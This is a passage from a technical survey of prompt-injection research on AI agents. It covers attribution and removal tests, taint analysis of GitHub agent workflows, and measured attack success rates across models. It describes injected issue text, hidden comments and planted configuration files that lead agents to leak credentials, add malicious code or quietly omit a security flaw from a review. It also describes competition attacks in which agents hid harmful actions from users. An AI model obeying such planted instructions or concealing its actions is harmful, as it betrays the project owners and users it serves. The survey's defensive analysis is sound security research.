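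Both kinds of test normally require running the model again, but NeuroTaint's judge only predicts the result. It receives the original history and a version with the source replaced, and estimates whether the agent would still make the call. One passage in the paper describes this step as querying the agent again, but the printed prompt calls for a prediction. The confidence score is also the judge's own estimate.

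A prediction takes only 457 tokens on average, and a model can probably judge an obvious instruction correctly. NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 TaintBench scenarios that involve influence on the choice of action, but those scenarios were designed to have clear causes. The judge may do worse when an apparently irrelevant sentence steers the agent, since models often fail to recognise which words affect them.

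*AttriGuard* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, reruns the agent with a weakened form of the outside text. Small, harmless differences in planning add up until the two runs are no longer comparable, and a model may phrase the same tool call differently each time. AttriGuard therefore replays the recorded steps up to the decision it is testing and accepts calls that are close enough to the originals. This replay may hide some influence, because an earlier step that the courier's page had already affected would still be in the history.

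### Scoring every part of the context

Removal tests take a lot of compute when the context is long. A context of 98 sentences has about 3 × 10²⁹ possible combinations of sentences to keep or remove. Context attribution methods estimate each sentence's effect from a small sample of these combinations. *ContextCite* (2024), an influential early method, needed only 32 samples in an example of that length.

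ContextCite removes a random set of sentences and computes how likely the model would be to give its original answer from the rest. After repeating this, it fits a simple equation:

score of the answer ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if not, *b* is a constant, and the weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's estimated influence. The fitting method, Lasso, sets most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter.

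Random removal handles duplicates better than removing one text at a time, because some samples leave out both copies. In the refund example, with every combination equally likely, a simple linear fit gives the page and the email a weight of ½ each. But with *k* copies, each gets a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, so ten copies would get about 0.002 each. A sample of 32 combinations would also have only a 3% chance of including one that leaves out all ten. An attacker who repeated an instruction in ten places could therefore make every copy look unimportant.

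Yuan and colleagues saw credit split this way when they ran ContextCite on their documents. A passage with a copy elsewhere received about a third of the score of a comparable passage without one. The rankings were only moderately stable between 64 and 128 samples, so chance also affects which passages rank highest.

Later methods reduce the computation or measure something slightly different. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of removing each source, for instance by substituting a smaller model, which makes the scores less faithful to the original model. SelfCite (2025) scores a citation by whether the answer depends on the cited text and whether that text is enough to produce it. ARC-JSD (2026) measures how much removing a sentence changes the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs.

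Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on one model and their own versions of several other methods on six models. They measured how well each method could tell whether an answer came from the passages or the model's memory, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ContextCite scored 0.507. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667. The best approach, comparing the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without any passages, averaged 0.79. This comparison mostly reveals whether the model already knew the value, and Abbas and colleagues consider it too inaccurate to act on.

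These methods were not designed for that task, and despite their low scores they are a reasonable way to choose which passages to test first. To decide whether the courier's page caused a refund, an auditor should still remove or replace the page and anything that repeats it, then run the agent several times.

### Influence that the user asked for

Some recent defences use removal tests to decide whether to allow a tool call. *CausalArmor* (2026) compares how much the call depends on the user's request with how much it depends on untrusted text. If the call depends more on the untrusted text, CausalArmor treats it as a possible attack.

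In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) show why this can go wrong. A user asks an agent to pay Alice, and the agent looks up her account number with a banking tool. The payment now depends heavily on the tool's result, as it should. In 24 matched cases, they moved one necessary value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result and left the action unchanged. The removal score moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases with both scoring models. On average, it moved further than when they kept the source the same and made the action unauthorised. They rebuilt CausalArmor's score from its published description because they could not get the code.

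AttriGuard had a related problem in their tests. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the matched unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It was much more useful against hostile text in live runs of 14 tasks, where it reduced the rate of unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9%.

Even a perfect measurement of influence would have this limitation, because it contains no information about what the user wanted. The shop has to write down which inputs may affect which actions before anyone can judge whether an influence is a fault.

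## Reach and effect compared in GitHub workflows

Agents that work on GitHub are a good test of how far reach and influence can differ. One group of researchers traced strangers' text through thousands of real configurations, and another attacked live copies of several common configurations and recorded what the agents did.

### Strangers' text next to a project's credentials

Suppose the shop publishes its assistant's code on GitHub. Anyone with an account can open an issue to report a problem, or a pull request to propose a code change. The shop can define a workflow, a file of automated steps that GitHub runs on a temporary machine when someone opens either one. Workflows traditionally ran fixed commands, such as the project's tests. Many now start an agent to label the issue or review the change, and the agent's prompt has placeholders for the title and description that the stranger wrote.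 The agent often runs with the repository's credentials, which may let it edit issues or change code.

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) counted about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action. Another 2,200 refer to OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 to Google's.

The security company Aikido drew attention to the danger in December 2025. Daelman, in *PromptPwnd*, describes a workflow that sorted issues for Google's own Gemini command-line agent. The workflow stored each issue's text in environment variables, which keeps the text from running as a shell command, but also put that text into the prompt. In a private copy with test credentials, instructions in an issue made the agent publish those credentials. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report. Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, claims that at least five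 Fortune 500 companies were affected but does not name them. Daelman acknowledges that only some of the workflows with this pattern were confirmed to be exploitable.

In 2026, Microsoft reported injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. One attacker put instructions in a comment that browsers don't display but the model still receives. In a copy of a documentation project, an issue led the agent to add malicious code to a page and propose the change. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy for practice.

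### How TaintAWI traces the text

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, built a taint analyser for these workflows, called TaintAWI. Workflows call reusable components known as actions, so the researchers first needed rules for what each action does with its inputs. They collected 1,033 actions from GitHub's AI category and from searches, and had a language model read the documentation of each one to find out:

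- whether it runs an agent that can use tools, only gets text from a model, or uses no model at all
- which of its inputs become part of a prompt
- which of its outputs contain the model's text
- whether it can restrict who sets it off

Two of the researchers checked 100 of these records and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. They also reviewed the most widely used actions completely by hand. Only 21 of the 1,033 actions had an explicit setting for who may trigger them.

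TaintAWI's sources are the titles, descriptions and comments that outsiders write, along with branch names and commit messages. It has two kinds of sink: the prompt of an agent that can use tools, and a later command that uses the model's output, for example to change an issue's labels. Taint can reach the second kind only through the model, so TaintAWI assumes that a tainted prompt taints all of the model's output. It counts checks on who can start the agent as barriers, but not instructions telling the model to ignore injected commands.

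| Stage | Workflows |
|---|---|
| Analysed | 13,392 |
| Contain a path from an outsider's text to a sink | 881 |
| Reported, because no effective check keeps outsiders out | 519 |
| Confirmed by the researchers | 496 |

Checks on who could start the agent blocked 362 of the 881 paths. In 306 of these, the only protection was a restriction built into the action, and in 27 it was a check written by the workflow's developer. The actions' default settings therefore seem to protect more projects than developers' own checks do.

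Most of the reports come from following taint through the model. When Wang and colleagues gave CodeQL the same list of prompts to use as sinks, it raised 1,486 alerts but covered only 76 of the 496 confirmed cases, because it stopped tracking taint at the prompt. A manual check of 400 alerts raised only by other tools found 13 real cases that TaintAWI had missed.

### What the researchers confirmed

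Wang and colleagues manually reviewed all 519 reports and classed 496 as "confirmed exploitable under our threat model". They don't describe running the reported workflows or giving a model hostile text, and the only language model in their method read the actions' documentation. "Confirmed" therefore means that a path exists and an outsider can trigger the workflow. The 95.6% precision is the share of reports that passed this review, so it doesn't measure how often an attack would work.

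Some of the confirmed workflows may not be in use. Of the 343 previously unreported cases, the researchers prioritized 187 in repositories that had at least one star (a user's bookmark) or one successful workflow run. The other 156 apparently had neither. Still, maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases by the time of publication, which is good evidence that many of these configurations were unsafe. A maintainer has good reason to close such a path without waiting for proof that a model would follow an attacker's instructions.

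Many of the cases are also similar. Almost 80% use GitHub's AI Inference action, which in its basic form only returns text. Ninety-three of the 519 reports come from copies of an old GitHub template that asked a model to summarise each new issue in one paragraph or sentence and pasted the summary into a shell command. GitHub has since corrected the template. An attack on an old copy works only if the model's summary contains text that the shell will run, and the study doesn't test how often that would happen.

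In other cases, the outsider's text is meant to have an effect. OpenAI's Codex project had an agent that chose labels for each new issue and a script that applied them. An issue's text should determine its labels, so the path from the text to the script is a fault only if it lets the issue's author do more than influence the labels. Whether the path to the agent is a fault is a separate question, which depends on the agent's tools and credentials.

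### Attacks on live workflows

GitInject, which Isbarov and colleagues released in June 2026 and later revised, tests what happens after untrusted text reaches the prompt. For each run, it creates a temporary repository, opens an issue or pull request containing an attack, and lets GitHub run the real workflow. It then checks the repository for the attack's effects, such as a stolen credential in a public comment. When an attack tries to make a reviewing agent overlook a planted security flaw, a language model judges the review, and the researchers checked every verdict they report.

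The tests covered eleven named attacks on agents from four providers, with five runs for each combination of attack, workflow and model. The table shows how many attacks worked on each model, grouped by where the hostile text was.

| Model | In the pull request's description or the issue | In a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
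| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 4 of 30 | 14 of 18 |

In the first column, a stranger's text could reach the prompt in all 30 combinations, but the attack failed in 26. A taint query finds these paths most easily. Two of the four successes were against GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

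The column leaves out an attack that needs very little influence. A pull request with an extremely long description makes the project pay for all the text the model reads. The attack worked on all four workflows where the researchers tried it. On Claude Opus 4.7, a run cost the project $1.11 if the agent gave the long answer the attacker wanted and $0.32 if it refused.

Live runs also showed that a path that seemed open was closed to outsiders. In one case outside the eleven, text in a test's error message led an agent to replace a published release with unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's account, the workflow never started, because for changes from a fork GitHub omits a field that the workflow checks. A person reading the workflow file could easily miss that, so some of TaintAWI's 496 confirmed paths may be closed for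 similar reasons.

### A file that arrives with the pull request

The table's second column concerns a file that most coding agents look for when they start. Developers use it to describe a project's conventions, such as how to run the tests. Claude's is called `CLAUDE.md`, and OpenAI's and Google's agents have their own versions. The agent's software loads the file as instructions from the project's owner. But a workflow that reviews a pull request often downloads the proposed version of the code first, so the stranger may have just added or changed the file.

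The totals of 4 in 30 and 14 in 18 come from partly different attacks, so they overstate or understate the file's effect by an unknown amount. Isbarov and colleagues also made direct comparisons, keeping the model and workflow fixed and moving the payload between the description and the file. In the 14 comparisons for the seven models that the file could compromise, ten attacks succeeded only through the file and the other four succeeded through either one. The remaining two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted both attacks in both places.

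The researchers call the payloads identical in one passage and "semantically identical" in another, and their examples for the manipulated review use different pretexts. Wording could therefore explain part of the difference in results between locations. A further test makes this less likely, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another model rewrote each of two attacks ten times for each location. All 20 versions in the file worked, and all 20 in the description failed.

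The manipulated review is a clear example of influence. Without the added file, Claude pointed out the planted flaw. With a file that put this kind of flaw outside the scope of the review, Claude commented on other matters and did not mention the flaw. Because the file's effect was to remove a comment, a method that looks for traces of an input in the output, as PRISM does, would find little.

The software around the model also affects whether an attack works. When Isbarov and colleagues moved two of the Claude attacks to GitLab and Hugging Face, two other sites that host code, the file worked in every run on both. Text in the description failed on GitLab, as it had on GitHub, but on Hugging Face it stole a credential in five of five runs and manipulated the review in one of five. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate a stranger's description from the owner's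 instructions, but they didn't examine the agent.

### Why TaintAWI would miss the file

Wang and colleagues count workspace files that an agent reads as part of the problem. But the sources they list for TaintAWI are all fields of the GitHub event, such as an issue's description or a commit message, and don't include files that the workflow downloads with a pull request. If a workflow had a fixed prompt with no placeholders, TaintAWI would presumably find no path to the agent, even if the agent loaded a stranger's configuration file at startup.

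The last step of this path is in software outside the analysed code, as with the connections that AgentFlow restores. Nothing in the workflow file passes the configuration file to the agent, so an analyser would need a rule that this agent reads it, and someone would have to keep that rule current. For example, Google's agent can now load custom commands from a different type of file. Isbarov and colleagues mention this as a possible route but didn't test it.

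They did test closing the known route by deleting all Markdown files (the format these configuration files use) from the downloaded code before the agent started. This cut successful pull-request attacks from nine to three, but it also made the agent fail one of five ordinary review tasks. Of the three remaining attacks, two used the description and one was the attack on the project's budget. This defence doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, because the hostile file never reaches the model.

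One of TaintAWI's recommendations is a less reliable way to reduce reach. Wang and colleagues advise developers to put only an issue's number in the prompt and let the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. TaintAWI should then stop flagging the workflow, since an outsider can't write anything in an issue number. But the agent still reads the outsider's text, now as a tool result. Daelman reports that when anyone could start a Claude workflow, it was almost always possible to steal a privileged token, even if Claude had fetched the text with its own tools. The change may help with models that are less likely to follow instructions in tool results than in the developer's prompt, but auditors should still list the issue as an input.

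### From five runs to 272,000 attempts

On GitHub, every combination in GitInject either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five, but five runs are too few to show that an attack always or never works. At 95% confidence, five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 43.4% per run, and five successes with a rate as low as 56.6%. If an attack worked 10% of the time, all five runs would fail 59% of the time, yet an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The results also cover only the eleven named attacks.

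The three Claude models together give somewhat stronger evidence. Four attacks through descriptions and issues failed against them in all 60 runs, which would put the success rate below about 6% if it were the same in every run. A rate of 1% would also fit these results, since 60 attempts at that rate would all fail more than half the time.

A much larger test did find rates of about 1% for two of these models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.0% for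 Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Attack attempts succeeded 2.51% of the time against coding agents, the closest match to GitHub workflows, compared with 4.82% against agents using other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the rate was lower for coding agents because their coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, were more like the examples used in safety training.

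They describe their rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Those conditions did favor attackers, but the average includes many poor attempts. When they reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than five times its rate in the competition. A high figure was likely because some of those attacks had already worked on that model, but a real attacker would also reuse what works.

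The rate per attempt also does not measure how many tasks an attacker can eventually compromise. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, but participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of its 37 scenarios. They found at least one in every scenario for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Newer models and persistent attackers

Newer models resist known attacks much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that attacks from that competition platform succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), attacks with a fixed goal succeeded on the first attempt in 0.8% of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.7% against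 Claude Opus 5 and none against Gemini 3.7 Flash.

These rates rise when the attacker can revise the text and try again. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measures this for agents that browse the web, and VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic for an agent that operates a graphical interface. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 4 Argon are without additional safeguards.

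| Model | Test | First attempt | After repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Web browsing (*BrowseSafe++*) | 2.05% | 30.66% within 64 |
| GPT-5.5 | Web browsing (*BrowseSafe++*) | 0.49% | 65.23% within 64 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Simulated tool use (Kurakin and colleagues) | Not reported | 13% within 150, 34% within 320 |

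The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. Even for a single model, the setting can matter more than the number of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but failed often in the graphical one.

Resistance also depends on the attacker's skill. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack in the first 150 attempts when an older, weaker Gemini model wrote the attacks, but only 87% when another copy of Argon wrote them. Three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted only 1% by the end of the full test. Kurakin and colleagues used harmless actions as the attacker's goals, so the rates for harmful ones might be lower.

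For a public repository, the rates after repeated attempts are probably more relevant. Anyone can copy its workflow files into a private repository and practise there, so the project's owner might see only the final version of the attack. The attacker that Microsoft observed seems to have practised in a public copy.

The attacker's goal also affects how often an attack succeeds. In *On Task, Off Track*, the first attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 0.8% of the time when the attacker wanted an unrelated action, and 13.7% when the attacker wanted a wrong result close to the user's task. In *BrowseSafe++*, repeated attempts changed Claude Sonnet 5's answer in 40.57% of the tasks with that goal, but made it change something in an application in only 7.90% of the tasks where that was the goal. A manipulated code review is an attack that stays close to the user's task, because the agent still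 writes a review but leaves something out.

Even a failed attack can influence an agent. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models, attackers hijacked Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. Hijackings can explain at most 8.4 points of that 22.4-point drop, so at least 14 points must come from runs in which the attack failed but the hostile text still kept the agent from doing its job.
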